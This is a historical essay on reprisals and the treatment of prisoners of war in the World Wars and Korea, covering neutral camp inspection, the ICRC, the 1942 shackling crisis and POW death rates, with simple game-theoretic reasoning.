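American policy did not encourage brutality toward Japanese soldiers, according to Morrow, but brutality was widespread among the troops. In August 1942 a patrol of 25 US Marines on Guadalcanal went looking for Japanese soldiers who were said to want to surrender. The Japanese killed all but three of the Marines. Many Marines believed the report of a surrender had been a trap, although it may have been a mistake. Wounded Japanese soldiers also sometimes set off grenades when Americans approached. With *e* = 1 and *L* = 50, a Marine who put the chance of a trick at 20% would accept a surrender only if the prisoner was worth more than 11 to him.

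American commanders wanted prisoners for the information they could give, and some offered three days' leave and ice cream to soldiers who brought one in alive. The reward raised *v* for the soldier but did not reduce his fear that a surrender was a trick.

Ferguson reports that the Allies captured about one Japanese soldier for every 100 they killed in late 1944, and one for every seven by July 1945. He credits Allied efforts to make their own troops take prisoners and to persuade the Japanese that surrender was safe. The improvement is compatible with Dollery and Parsons's scepticism, because most Japanese soldiers died even at the better rate. Hunger and isolation may explain some of the change. The Japanese force on Okinawa also included many local conscripts, who were probably less willing to die for the emperor, and this may have contributed too.

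### Normandy and the Ardennes

In Normandy in June 1944, soldiers of the 12th SS Panzer Division murdered about 150 Canadian prisoners. They shot some at a regimental headquarters after interrogation. Fanaticism and anger at heavy losses are more likely explanations for these killings than fear of treachery, because those prisoners had already given up their weapons and reached the rear. Canadian soldiers who heard about the murders then killed some SS men who tried to surrender.

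On 17 December 1944, during the German offensive in the Ardennes, SS troops under Joachim Peiper shot 84 American prisoners near Malmedy in Belgium. Peiper's column was hurrying to the river Meuse and had few men to spare as guards, but it had sent other prisoners to the rear. A week later, American forces had surrounded Peiper at La Gleize, where he held about 150 more Americans. He left them alive when he escaped on foot. He also left his own wounded to the Americans, and had tried to negotiate their return with a captured American major. The Americans could have retaliated against these wounded, so his men had a reason to spare the prisoners even if their attitudes had not changed.

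Dozens of Americans survived the shooting at Malmedy, and news of it spread within hours. On 21 December the headquarters of the US 328th Infantry Regiment ordered its men to shoot SS troops and paratroopers on sight and take none of them prisoner. On New Year's Day, soldiers of another American division killed about 60 German prisoners at Chenogne. General George Patton wrote in his diary that he hoped to conceal such shootings, and the army prosecuted nobody for them.

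### What armies could do about it

Armies could change the captor's choice with punishments or rewards. The soldier who values a prisoner at only 1.5 gains from accepting a surrender when *p* is below 1%. If he also faces a 5% chance of being punished for killing the prisoner, and counts that punishment as a loss of 40, the expected penalty is 2 and the limit rises to 5%. A reward worth 2 for bringing the man in alive has the same effect. Rewards are easier to administer because the soldier can produce a live prisoner as proof, whereas a prosecutor needs witnesses willing to testify against a comrade.

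The US Army prosecuted two men after soldiers killed more than 70 Italian and German prisoners near Biscari, Sicily, in July 1943. A court martial sentenced Sergeant Horace West to life imprisonment, but the army released him after little more than a year. Another court martial acquitted Captain John Compton, who said he had been following General Patton's instructions. Before the invasion, Patton had told his men to kill enemies who fought until they were overwhelmed and then surrendered. Many of his soldiers had heard him say this, although the army's written rules required restraint.

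Morrow argues that even irregular punishment can help prevent a feud. An army can identify its own offenders much more easily than the enemy can, so it can punish the man responsible. Enemy soldiers who take revenge usually punish someone else, whose comrades may then want revenge. Soldiers have less reason to take revenge if they believe the other army disciplines its own men, though during a battle they rarely had much evidence that it did.

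Battlefield killings could spread through an army without changing how its government ran its camps. By the winter of 1944–45 Germany held tens of thousands of Americans, and the United States held hundreds of thousands of Germans. If either government had made killing prisoners official policy, it would have put all its own men in enemy hands at risk. It was safer to deny a killing, or to leave it for a trial after the war. Commanders also had their own uses for live prisoners.

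The main exceptions were policies that leaders had adopted for reasons other than reciprocity. On 6 June 1941, more than two weeks before it invaded the Soviet Union and before any German soldier had died there, Germany ordered its army to execute captured Soviet political officers.

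## Neutral inspection of prison camps

A government at war cannot see inside the enemy's prison camps. It hears about them from escaped men, censored letters and rumour, and must guess whether its soldiers are suffering because of enemy policy, one brutal commandant or bad luck. Morrow calls this uncertainty "noise". In the Second World War, for example, American submarines sank Japanese ships carrying American prisoners. A government that retaliated for every death or bad report could start a feud over abuse that never happened.

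Suppose the enemy abuses its prisoners in one month out of ten. Reports of abuse reach home in 90% of those months, but also in 30% of the months when treatment is decent. Over 100 months there would be 9 true reports and 27 false ones, so a quarter of the reports would be true. If a neutral inspector's visits cut false reports to 3% of the decent months, about three-quarters of the reports would be true.

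Inspectors also make abuse harder to hide. In the earlier example of the repeated game, exposing nine in ten abuses instead of one in ten would halve the weight a government must place on the future for restraint to be in its interest, from 0.87 to 0.43. Even full exposure should do little to restrain a captor who cares neither what happens to his own captured men nor what other people think of him.

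Neutrals can also carry complaints, which lets a government ask for a remedy before it retaliates. They can deliver food that the captor would otherwise have to provide. In the First World War, much of this work was done by protecting powers, neutral states that looked after one belligerent's nationals held by the other.

### American inspectors in Germany

The United States represented British interests in Berlin and German interests in London until early 1917. D. J. McCarthy, a doctor who inspected camps for the American embassy in Berlin, describes the work in *The Prisoner of War in Germany*. Britain was already letting an American diplomat visit its German prisoners freely when it proposed mutual inspection in early 1915. Germany had little new to gain by agreeing, but it could have lost those visits by refusing, and its public was worried about the German civilians Britain had interned.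 Spain inspected camps for France and, under a looser understanding, for Russia. In March 1915 Marye, the American ambassador in Petrograd, reported that Austria-Hungary wanted a similar agreement with Russia.

Prisoners could speak to McCarthy out of the guards' hearing, unless they were under punishment. Britain wanted unannounced visits, but McCarthy thought surprise added little, because nobody could transform a camp of ten thousand men for a day, and the prisoners would tell him what they had eaten the week before.

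In the first year the inspectors left some damaging findings out of their reports, hoping this would make German officials more willing to correct abuses. The officials took the omissions as a sign of weakness, and McCarthy found that reporting everything worked better.

The government in Berlin was fairly sensitive to neutral opinion, but the generals who ran Germany's army districts often were not, and they could ignore Berlin's orders. By 1916 at least 80% of prisoners worked in farming and industry, many of them far from the main camps and under the unchecked authority of an ordinary soldier.

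Some camps were better than their reputation. The Red Cross in London had recorded Friedrichsfeld as a bad camp, and McCarthy visited because of complaints. He found a theatre, flower beds and workshops where disabled prisoners learned trades. The camp jail held only two British soldiers, both at the request of their own senior sergeant.

### The inspection of Minden

McCarthy and a colleague named Taylor visited Minden, in north-western Germany, apparently in July 1916. The camp held 8,682 prisoners, 615 of them British, confined to five enclosed blocks. An officer from the army district accompanied the inspectors. The embassy liked having such an officer there because he could order changes on the spot and did not take criticism of a camp personally.

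The inspectors examined the barracks, tasted the midday meal and heard complaints. Prisoners said that guards let police dogs loose in the barracks at night, and a sergeant showed the inspectors the scars of a bite. The commandant replied that the dogs were looking for tunnels and stayed on the leash. Three men in the punishment barracks had to sleep on the bare floor. They said they had done nothing except report sick, and nobody on the staff could explain why they were there. The hospital was crowded with badly wounded men who had come almost straight from the front. It had no trained nurses, and four of the men had died of tetanus.

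When McCarthy tried to talk to prisoners alone, a German interpreter would edge close enough to listen. One of the commandant's officers sneered at the complaints until McCarthy threatened to abandon the inspection. The commandant then sent the officer away.

The commandant agreed at once to let a British lay preacher visit the dying, and to move a man who was having convulsions to a better hospital. The inspectors put the other complaints in their report. In a covering letter they argued that the real purpose of the regime was to make British sergeants and corporals volunteer for work, which a tacit agreement barred Germany from ordering them to do. The embassy routinely sent copies of its reports to the British and German governments, and the German copies eventually reached the commandant.

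The embassy's rule was to return to a bad camp within a month. McCarthy writes that the more serious abuses had been corrected by the time of a follow-up inspection, though the staff's attitude was much the same. He wanted inspection to become part of international law, so he had a reason to present it as a success.

During the first visit more than a hundred Russian prisoners had surrounded the inspectors and demanded relief so angrily that McCarthy feared violence. He told them he could not act for them, but the changes he won for the British applied to everyone in the camp. Germany housed the Allied nationalities together, hoping they would come to dislike one another, so American and Spanish inspectors improved conditions for prisoners they did not represent. This could help many prisoners, because only about 30,000 of the 1.65 million enlisted prisoners in Germany in August 1916 were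 British.

### The card index in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private Swiss body, had only ten members when the First World War began. 1914-1918-online's *International Committee of the Red Cross* (2015) describes how the ICRC set up a prisoner-tracing agency that employed some 3,000 people over the course of the war. By the end, the agency had more than six million index cards on about 2.5 million people. It left most tracing on the Russian front to the Danish Red Cross, while Italy and Austria-Hungary exchanged their data directly.

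Families learned from the cards that a man was alive. The cards also gave him some protection, because a captor who had reported holding him would have to account for him if he disappeared. The ICRC sent 54 missions to 524 camps in Europe and to others in Africa and Asia. It gave its reports to the governments concerned, and published and sold them.

### The duties of 1929

States wrote neutral inspection into the Geneva Convention of July 1929. Delegates of the protecting power could visit any place where a captor held prisoners of war and talk to them, as a general rule without witnesses. Prisoners could elect representatives and complain to the protecting power, and the captor could not punish them for complaining, even if the complaint was groundless. Each government had to open an information bureau and send out weekly updates on the prisoners it held.

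The convention also dealt with trials, which had caused much trouble in the First World War. At Schneidemühl, McCarthy met six British privates whom a German court had sentenced to two or three months. They served their time and were released, but the commandant had appealed, and the court then sentenced them to twelve or fifteen months without a lawyer to defend them. The convention required the captor to notify the protecting power at least three weeks before a trial and to let the prisoner have a lawyer. The captor could not execute a prisoner until three months after the protecting power had received details of the case.

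The captor could still reject individual delegates, and the ICRC could work only with the consent of the governments concerned.

### Visits and parcels in the Second World War

Between 1939 and 1945, the ICRC made 11,000 visits to camps for prisoners of war and interned civilians, and distributed relief there worth 3.5 billion Swiss francs. American Red Cross volunteers packed more than 27 million parcels, according to Google Arts & Culture, and the ICRC arranged their transport to the camps. Its tracing agency passed on some 120 million messages between prisoners and their families. The ICRC's history of the agency counts about 25 million cards, while the ICRC's *The Tracing Archives* estimates 36 million.

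American diplomats represented Britain in Berlin until December 1941. Wylie and Crossland report in *The Korean War and the post-war prisoners of war (POW) regime, 1945-1956* that most of the British protests these diplomats delivered received satisfactory replies. Switzerland then represented Britain and Germany to each other, which helped it prevent several crises. It also mediated in the 1942 dispute over the shackling of prisoners.

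Yet about 70% of the war's prisoners had no neutral state to protect them. Germany rejected Swedish efforts to protect Polish prisoners, arguing that Poland no longer existed. After Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviet Union tried and failed to arrange Swedish protection, and neither side's prisoners on that front had a protecting power. The Soviet Union also refused to accept that Switzerland was neutral.

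Japan typically denied outside help to its non-Western prisoners. It also restricted the movements of Swiss diplomats and ICRC delegates so tightly that most of its European prisoners had to survive without their help.

After France's defeat in 1940, Germany let Georges Scapini, an official of the collaborating Vichy government, represent the 1.8 million French soldiers it still held. Germany wanted this unusual arrangement to strengthen support for Vichy among the prisoners, and it gave Scapini less authority than a protecting power should have had. He could hardly confront Germany while its army occupied much of his country.

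### Whether inspection could replace reciprocity

Historians have usually attributed Germany's fairly good treatment of British prisoners to self-interest, reciprocity and Nazi racial ideas, which ranked the British above most other captives. In *Barbed Wire Diplomacy*, Wylie (2010) gives much of the credit to Britain's skill in working through neutral intermediaries.

These explanations are difficult to separate because the captor decided which prisoners the inspectors could see. If captors admit inspectors mainly where they already have a reason to behave well, prisoners in inspected camps will be better off than those in other camps even if inspection has no effect.

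Minden is better evidence because the same camp seems to have improved after a visit. Inspection there even helped Russian prisoners, whose government had done little for them. But McCarthy had influence because he had the right to speak for Britain, which held German prisoners. The Russians therefore benefited from reciprocity between Britain and Germany that would otherwise not have covered them.

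There was little reciprocity on the German–Soviet front for inspections to extend. Swedish inspectors would probably have made little difference even if Germany had admitted them, because Stalin treated captured Soviet soldiers as traitors and Germany's leaders had planned a war of extermination. Food deliveries might still have saved lives. In the Far East, the ICRC probably did more for prisoners than the protecting power did, as Wylie and Crossland note, although it too could reach few of them.

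### The rules of 1949 and the Korean War

Governments rewrote the conventions in 1949 with these gaps in mind. Protecting powers now had duties in 34 of the 143 articles on prisoners of war. If a prisoner had no protecting power, the captor had to ask another neutral state or an impartial organisation to take its place. If that failed, the captor had to request or accept the help of a humanitarian body such as the ICRC. The conventions also ruled out arrangements like Scapini's. ICRC delegates gained a right to visit prisoners of war, which had required the captor's consent under the 1929 text.

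The ICRC nearly lost its role as a supervisor. The Soviet Union condemned the ICRC's wartime record, and an American Red Cross delegate wanted to replace its name in the draft with "competent international body". A 1948 conference in Stockholm voted ten to eight to keep the ICRC.

The Soviet Union accepted the new convention with the reservation that it would not recognise a substitute chosen by the captor unless the prisoners' own government agreed. It feared that a captor would choose a friendly state to inspect its treatment of Soviet prisoners. American officials feared that Moscow would choose a communist ally to look after captured Americans.

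The Korean War began in June 1950, before the conventions were in force for either side. Both sides promised to respect the conventions' humanitarian principles, but neither appointed a protecting power at the start. The Western governments fighting under the United Nations did not recognise North Korea and feared that appointing one would give it legitimacy. When they reconsidered in early 1951, the only realistic candidates with embassies in Pyongyang were the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia.

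By the end of 1951 the ICRC had sent North Korea 200 messages and received two replies, but it still visited camps in the South. The UN command complained that it was applying the rules alone, but expelling the delegates would have damaged its reputation, lent weight to accusations that it was using germ warfare, and ended any hope of getting aid to its own captured men. This is the clearest case of inspection continuing when the enemy did not reciprocate, though the captor still had something to gain, mostly from parties other than the enemy.

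The command also tried to restrict the delegates. It demanded to comment on their reports before the reports went to UN headquarters, and declined to recognise the ICRC's role under all four conventions "because of what its delegates might discover and report". This suggests that inspection put pressure on the command.

Wylie and Crossland argue that the Korean War taught Western governments that they were better off avoiding protecting powers. Britain, France and Egypt used them in the Suez crisis of 1956, but states have used them only three times since. Both sides have to agree on a neutral state, and a government that denies it is at war, or denies that its enemy is a legitimate state, does not want to negotiate over one. A protecting power may also press political and legal complaints, whereas the ICRC confines itself mainly to humanitarian help. Governments have therefore found the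 ICRC easier to accept, and according to the ICRC's casebook, it has come to be recognised as the protecting power's substitute.

### Confidentiality and its critics

The ICRC became more cautious during the Korean War. In November 1951 it declared that "instead of passing judgement, the Red Cross must bring help". Today it usually raises abuses with the authorities in private. It condemns a government publicly only after trying every other reasonable way to influence that government and weighing the risk to the people the ICRC is trying to help.

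The ICRC argues that confidentiality protects its staff and builds the trust it needs to gain access. Kellenberger (2004), then its president, adds in *Speaking out or remaining silent in humanitarian work* that anything the organisation says in one country quickly becomes known in every other country where it works. It might therefore lose access to prisoners in an unrelated war after making a public accusation.

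Critics think the ICRC gives up too much for access. Its failure to speak out about the Holocaust did lasting damage to its reputation. Wylie and Crossland think its post-war discretion was probably wise, but say it has left the conventions largely unsupervised and let governments break them without fear of serious censure. The Geneva Observer's *The Silent Failure of the International Committee of the Red Cross* makes a similar complaint about the war in Ukraine, where the ICRC has struggled to reach many prisoners. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, replied that giving up confidentiality would reduce its work elsewhere, and that it was not an advocacy group.

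Her argument is strongest where delegates already visit prisoners, because speaking out could end those visits. Where a captor bars delegates, silence protects only prisoners held elsewhere, and the ICRC cannot show how many of them would lose its help if it spoke out. McCarthy's experience in Germany counts somewhat against silence, since commandants made more changes once his reports left nothing out. But he sent those reports to governments, one of which held German prisoners.

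## The shackling crisis of 1942 and other wartime reprisals

In October 1942 Germany bound the hands of more than a thousand British and Canadian prisoners, and Britain and Canada handcuffed the same number of Germans in return. All three countries had ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention, which banned reprisals against prisoners, and Switzerland already looked after British prisoners in Germany and German prisoners in Britain. Even so, some prisoners in Germany spent nearly fourteen months in restraints.

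### Dieppe and Sark

On 19 August 1942 about 6,100 Allied troops, most of them Canadian, raided the French port of Dieppe. The raid failed and the Germans captured 1,946 Canadians. William Southam, a Canadian brigadier, had carried a copy of the plan ashore against orders, and the Germans found it on the beach, according to the Prisoners of War Museum's *Prisoners bound as a result of the Dieppe Raid*. The plan included an instruction to tie prisoners' hands "wherever possible" so that they could not destroy their documents, according to Legion Magazine's *The Battle of Bowmanville*.

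Germany threatened to chain the men it had captured at Dieppe. The War Office in London replied at once, before investigating, that it would cancel any order to bind prisoners. Germany then dropped the matter.

The two governments never agreed on whether the raiders had tied anyone up. Britain found no evidence that the raiders had bound the prisoners they brought back to England. The historian Alfred de Zayas, whose summary appears in the ICRC's *The Shackling of Prisoners*, relies on German witnesses who described many men tied up during the raid. Both accounts could be true, because the raiders had to leave behind most of the Germans they caught.

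On the night of 3 October ten British raiders landed on Sark, a Channel Island under German occupation. They captured five Germans and tied their hands, because the way back to the boats led past a German barracks. According to the British statement in Papers Past's *Nazi Prisoners Shackled*, four broke away shouting, and the raiders shot them to stop them raising the alarm. Germany implied that at least one man had escaped and that the British had shot two others because they resisted being tied.

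### How many prisoners each side bound

On 8 October Germany announced that it had bound 1,376 prisoners, mainly Canadians from Dieppe. Britain gave Germany until noon on 10 October to unbind them. When the deadline passed, Britain and Canada handcuffed the same number of Germans, 107 officers and 1,269 men. A newspaper dispatch from the day before, in the IBCC Digital Archive's *British prisoners in chains*, places all of these Germans in Canadian camps, but it describes only a plan. Time's *Men in Manacles* reported that officials in both Britain and Canada were searching jails and courthouses for enough handcuffs.

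Britain reasonably argued that soldiers on a raid may need to tie a prisoner's hands for a short time, and that this is very different from binding a man in a camp far from the fighting. Although it also pointed out that the Geneva Convention forbade reprisals against prisoners, it then bound Germans in camps as a reprisal.

Germany had warned that it would triple the number if Britain retaliated, and it began to do so. Accounts differ on how many men it bound. The Prisoners of War Museum says that about 1,500 were bound at the start at Lamsdorf alone, a large camp in what is now Poland, and another 800 after the British reprisal. De Zayas writes that Hitler ordered his forces to bind all British prisoners. If Hitler gave such an order, the camps did not carry it out, since Germany held about 90,000 British prisoners and even 4,128, three times the original 1,376, would have been less than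 5% of them. The 1,376 is best read as the number Germany announced, and the true number was probably higher from the first day.

According to Time magazine, Germany had the advantage in this contest because it held far more prisoners. The table uses the magazine's estimates to show what would have happened if both sides had kept tripling.

| Prisoners bound by each side | Share of 90,000 British prisoners in German hands | Share of 23,000 German prisoners in British hands |
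|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,376 | 2% | 6% |
| 4,128 | 5% | 18% |
| 12,384 | 14% | 54% |
| 37,152 | 41% | more than Britain held |

If Germany had kept increasing the number of prisoners it shackled and Britain had matched it, Britain would have run out of German prisoners to shackle at the third increase. Britain also held some 262,000 Italians, but Time magazine doubted that Germany cared enough about them to be deterred. Britain and Canada did not match even the first increase.

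### Canada's reluctance and the revolt at Bowmanville

Canada had more at stake than Britain. Most of the men Germany had bound were Canadian, and Canada held a large proportion of Britain's German prisoners. Winston Churchill, now prime minister, telephoned his Canadian counterpart, Mackenzie King, to discuss the reprisal. King's government reluctantly agreed but bound only captured soldiers, not airmen or sailors.

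Sources disagree about what Canadians wanted. A correspondent in Ottawa reported at the time that the demand for reprisals was universal, but Legion Magazine's later account, *The ties that bind*, describes the public as opposed to shackling out of fear for Canadians in German camps. Opinion may have changed once the initial anger had passed and families saw that the reprisal had not freed anyone.

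The German prisoners at Bowmanville, Ontario, lived in a former boys' school with an indoor pool, and those who gave their parole could leave the camp to ski. When the order to shackle them arrived, they barricaded themselves in the buildings with hockey sticks, bricks and bottles. The guards, mostly veterans of the First World War, flooded one building with a fire hose. A prisoner fractured a guard's skull with a jam jar, and a guard in a watchtower shot and wounded a prisoner. Newly trained soldiers came in with baseball bats, which did not intimidate the Germans. They then came in with rifles and bayonets, which they had orders not to use. The revolt ended after three days, and no one died.

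Prisoners in Germany had a much harder time. At first guards tied their hands with cord for twelve hours a day, which made it difficult to eat or use the latrine and gave many men sores. At Lamsdorf the camp authorities also stopped food parcels, cigarettes and letters, and banned sports and classes. Losing the parcels as winter approached was probably worse than being tied. Guards who found a man with loosened bonds might make him stand for hours with his nose and toes against a wall and his wrists shackled high behind his back.

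### Why the public reprisals stayed mild

Germany bound more prisoners, and some of its camps added other hardships. But neither government announced that it would starve, flog or shoot prisoners over the dispute. Each held tens of thousands of the other's men and had good reason to expect that the other would copy whatever it did. By binding exactly 1,376 Germans, Britain showed that it would retaliate but did not intend to go further than Germany had.

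Shackling was also easy to reverse. A government could unshackle its prisoners within an hour without losing anything, whereas an execution would have given the other side deaths to avenge. Wylie's explanation gives more weight to law and custom. He argues that the customary norms on prisoners remained resilient and effective between Britain and Germany, even in a war in which governments routinely abandoned older restraints. The crisis fits either view, because both governments had broken the ban on reprisals but still acted as though there were things they could not openly do to a prisoner.

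Guards on both sides made the punishment milder still. Canadian guards dropped keys where prisoners could find them. Germany replaced the cord with handcuffs joined by a chain about 45 cm long, and prisoners learned to open them with a nail or the key from a food tin. Some German guards left a box of chains in each room, and one Canadian sergeant remembered men rummaging through it to pick out their own.

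Hitler also responded to the raids with a secret and far more brutal measure, the Commando Order of 18 October 1942, which told German forces to kill captured commandos even if they had surrendered. According to the Nuremberg judgment, reproduced on the French history website PHDN, the covering memorandum was signed by Alfred Jodl, the high command's operations chief. He later testified that he had opposed the order. Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT* (1946) records that a prosecutor at his trial reminded him of American soldiers who had landed in northern Italy to destroy a military target and were then shot by the Germans. Jodl agreed that this was murder.

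Germany wanted Britain to know that it was shackling prisoners and announced it on the radio, but it killed captured commandos in secret. This fits the prediction that restraint weakens when a captor can hide abuse. Britain could retaliate for the shackling, but it might not learn for months, if ever, that a missing commando had been taken alive.

### Unshackling

The Swiss government proposed that all three countries unshackle their prisoners at an agreed hour on 15 December, without affecting any country's position in the dispute over the raids. Britain and Canada unshackled theirs on 12 December, according to a statement by the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, in *Shackling of Prisoners* (Papers Past). Canada had pressed for this, and *Men in Manacles* (Vance, 1995) credits Canada with persuading Britain to stop. *Allied Unshackling* (Bridley, 2014) describes the shackling as a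 source of tension between Britain, Canada and the United States, which saw the matter differently.

Germany did not follow. Hansard's *Chained prisoners of war* records the war secretary, Sir James Grigg, admitting in January 1943 that British prisoners were still in shackles, although Germany had lifted its restrictions on their mail. Germany wanted an apology and a promise that British troops would never bind prisoners again, and did not want to appear to back down.

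The Red Cross suggested that Germany could save face by stopping without an announcement. Legion Magazine dates the end of the shackling to 2 December 1943. Many camps had given up the practice by then or kept it only as a formality. According to the Prisoners of War Museum, Germany received further British assurances before it stopped, so it may have got part of what it had asked for.

De Zayas credits the ICRC alone with breaking the cycle. That seems too generous, since the Allies stopped after Swiss diplomacy and Canadian pressure. But the ICRC appears to have given Germany a way out.

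The British reprisal lasted nine weeks and did not get any prisoners unshackled. It probably made matters worse, because Germany bound hundreds more men in response. The reprisal may not have been needed to deter Germany from something worse, since Germany already had reason to fear retaliation while Britain held 23,000 Germans. After Britain stopped, Germany kept its prisoners shackled for almost another year, although it treated them less harshly as time went on.

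### The French executions of 1944

French resistance fighters carried out a much deadlier reprisal in the last summer of the German occupation. Germany generally refused to treat captured resistance fighters as prisoners of war. In March 1944, after the battle of Glières in the Alpine department of Haute-Savoie, German forces and their French allies took 160 prisoners. They tortured most of them, then shot or deported them, according to Chemins de mémoire's *The Battle of Glières*.

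On 20 August 1944, German security police took about 120 people, mostly members of the Resistance, from Montluc prison in Lyon to a disused fort at Saint-Genis-Laval. The police shot them in small groups and burned the house where the bodies lay. About a thousand prisoners were still at Montluc. Yves Farge, who represented the new French government in the region, ordered the execution of 84 German prisoners in Haute-Savoie. He also had a letter sent to Werner Knab, the German security police chief in Lyon, warning that more Germans would die if Knab's men killed any more French prisoners.

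The Germans gave up Montluc by 24 August. Farge's threat may have helped save the people inside, though the Germans were also about to retreat from Lyon. Meanwhile, the ICRC got the French to postpone executing German prisoners by several days, and asked Germany to treat captured resistance fighters as prisoners of war. Germany did not answer. The French then shot 44 Germans at Annecy on 28 August and 40 more at Habère-Lullin on 2 September. Historians often round the total of 84 down to 80.

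The prisoners at Montluc were free by the time of the first executions. The French may still have hoped to protect captives elsewhere, but their choice of Habère-Lullin suggests they wanted revenge, because the Germans had killed 25 young people there the previous Christmas Eve. German troops in Haute-Savoie had surrendered on 19 August, the day before the massacre near Lyon, so those who surrendered that day could not have taken part in it.

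There is little sign that these executions ended German reprisals either. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Bauer Schrameck Falten Trial* concerns three officers of a German column that retreated across France in August and September 1944. A French court tried them for complicity in the reprisal killing of three captured resistance soldiers.

Several differences help explain why the French Resistance killed prisoners when Britain only handcuffed them. Britain had a working arrangement with Germany that protected some 90,000 captured British servicemen, and shooting German prisoners would have put that arrangement at risk. The Resistance had no such arrangement, because Germany was already killing its captured fighters. The Germans were also leaving the region, so they would soon be unable to retaliate there. Many resistance groups had no proper camps, which made prisoners very hard to hold. Edmond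 Réveil, a former resistance fighter, said in 2020 that his group had killed its German prisoners in June 1944, after fighting at Tulle, because it could neither feed nor guard them properly.

### When a threat is worth more than the reprisal

In these cases, the threats achieved more than the reprisals that followed them. In September 1942 Germany got what it wanted by threatening to chain the Dieppe prisoners, because Britain lost almost nothing by disowning a captured order. A month later Germany had already bound the men and was demanding an apology in public, so Britain could no longer give way without seeming to reward the abuse of its own soldiers.

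As at Plataea, dead hostages were useless for bargaining. Once the French had shot their 84 prisoners, Farge could not have made a new threat without finding more Germans to kill. Shackled prisoners were still useful as hostages, which made shackling less dangerous than shooting but also let the dispute drag on.

In each case, the prisoners who suffered had little or no control over the policy in dispute. The Canadians at Lamsdorf had not written the Dieppe plan, and the Germans at Bowmanville were an ocean away when the raiders landed on Sark. As in 1917, a reprisal could work only on a government that cared about its captured soldiers, and by early 1945 Hitler had begun to think about his very differently.

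### Hitler's proposal to renounce the Geneva Convention

In February 1945 Hitler considered renouncing the Geneva Convention. According to minutes of his conference on 19 February, he complained that the Western powers, like the Russians, were breaking international law by attacking German civilians and residential districts. He thought renunciation would show the enemy that Germany would fight by every means, and would urge Germans to resist to the utmost. Jodl gave another reason at Nuremberg. He said Hitler wanted to stop the large numbers of German soldiers in the West who were deserting because they expected good treatment.

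If Jodl was right, Hitler wanted his own soldiers to fear capture, so *b* in the repeated game was negative for him. An Allied threat to retaliate would have given him another reason to go ahead.

When Hitler asked Karl Dönitz, the head of the navy, for his opinion, Dönitz replied that renunciation would do more harm than good. The minutes also record the view that it would be better to carry out the necessary measures without warning and "at all costs to save face with the outer world". Jodl and Walther Hewel, the foreign ministry's representative, agreed with him.

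In a paper for Hitler dated 21 February, Jodl then concluded that the disadvantages of renouncing Germany's obligations far outweighed the advantages. He argued that Germany had made a mistake in 1914 by declaring war first and admitting that its march through Belgium was wrong, because this let the world blame it for the war. Openly renouncing international law, he argued, would repeat that mistake. He wrote that keeping the agreements need not restrict how Germany fought. If the British sank a German hospital ship, for example, Germany could sink a British one in reprisal and call it an accident.

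At Nuremberg the prosecutor suggested that Jodl had argued from usefulness rather than morality, and Jodl agreed completely. He explained that Hitler would have dismissed moral or legal arguments as "empty talk", so he had used the kind of reasoning that worked. Jodl was on trial for his life and had good reason to present himself as a secret defender of the convention. But his explanation is plausible, since he was writing for Hitler.

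The prosecution took Dönitz's remark about "measures" to mean that Germany should break the convention whenever it liked without saying so. Dönitz claimed he had meant disciplining German soldiers who surrendered, and the judges did not believe him. If the prosecution was right, concern for Germany's reputation would have protected prisoners only from abuses that outsiders could discover.

The part of Jodl's paper that the prosecutor read aloud does not mention the hundreds of thousands of Germans in Allied camps. An adviser would normally have listed their safety among the main reasons to keep the convention. But by Jodl's account Hitler thought these prisoners were being treated too well, so mentioning their safety might have made him more likely to renounce it. Hitler gave up the idea, and Germany never renounced the convention.

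## Death rates across the fronts of the Second World War

Germany refused from the start to apply the Geneva Convention to Soviet prisoners, and more than three million of them died. In his 2004 article, Ferguson put the death rate in German captivity at 57.5% for Soviet soldiers and 3.5% for British soldiers, a roughly sixteenfold difference.

Newer estimates of the Soviet rate are close to Ferguson's. *Jewish Soldiers, Nazi Captors* (Linenberg 2021) gives more than 55%, and *A 'Most Astonishing' Circumstance* (Jacques 2020) gives about 60%. Some of Ferguson's other rates need more correction. None of the figures below includes soldiers killed as they surrendered.

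| Captor | Prisoners | Ferguson's rate | Other counts | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Germany | Soviet | 57.5% | 55–60% | About 3.3 million deaths among 5.7 million prisoners, including those the SS shot |
| Soviet Union | German | 35.8% | 15% | The lower rate covers only prisoners in Soviet records |
| Japan | American | 33.0% | 40% | Includes prisoners who drowned on Japanese transport ships |
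| Japan | British | 24.8% | – | 12,433 deaths among 50,016 prisoners |
| Germany | British | 3.5% | 5% | The higher rate is official and includes camps in Italy |
| Germany | American | – | 1% | 1,121 deaths among 93,941 prisoners |
| France | German | 2.6% | – | Mostly men held after the war |
| United States | German | 0.15% | – | Mostly men who surrendered in 1945 |
| Britain | German | 0.03% | – | Mostly men who surrendered in 1945 |

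The death rate for Germans in Soviet hands is the least certain. Ferguson's figure matches a West German estimate of almost 1.1 million deaths, about half of them after the war ended. Soviet records list about 357,000 deaths among 2.4 million prisoners, but they leave out many men who died before anyone registered them. The West German estimate depends on guesses about soldiers who went missing. The true rate probably lies between the two.

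If reciprocity governed these death rates, enemies should have treated each other's men about equally well or badly. Germany and the Western Allies each lost few men in the other's captivity, while Germany and the Soviet Union each lost a great many. The war between Japan and the United States does not fit this pattern, because the United States broadly kept to the convention and Japan did not. Even where both sides had similar death rates, the similarity does not show that either was responding to the other.

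### The Soviet offer of July 1941

On 17 July 1941, less than four weeks after the German invasion, the Soviet Union offered through Sweden to observe the Hague rules of 1907 if Germany did the same. Germany rejected the offer in August and accused the Red Army of atrocities against German prisoners. On the day of the Soviet offer, Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the SS security police, ordered his men to search the prison camps for communist officials and Jews and execute them.

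Germany chose its policy before either side had taken a prisoner. Hitler told his generals in March 1941 to forget comradeship with Soviet soldiers. More than 80% of the 150 German divisions in the invasion later reported executing Soviet political officers, according to Linenberg. Some German officers objected that the shootings would damage discipline, so the army moved the shootings out of the camps to places nearby.

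Germany's legal excuse was that the Soviet Union had not ratified the 1929 convention. In September Wilhelm Canaris, the head of military intelligence, objected in writing that older international law still protected prisoners. Wilhelm Keitel, the chief of the high command, replied that such objections came from a chivalrous idea of war and that this war was "the destruction of an ideology".

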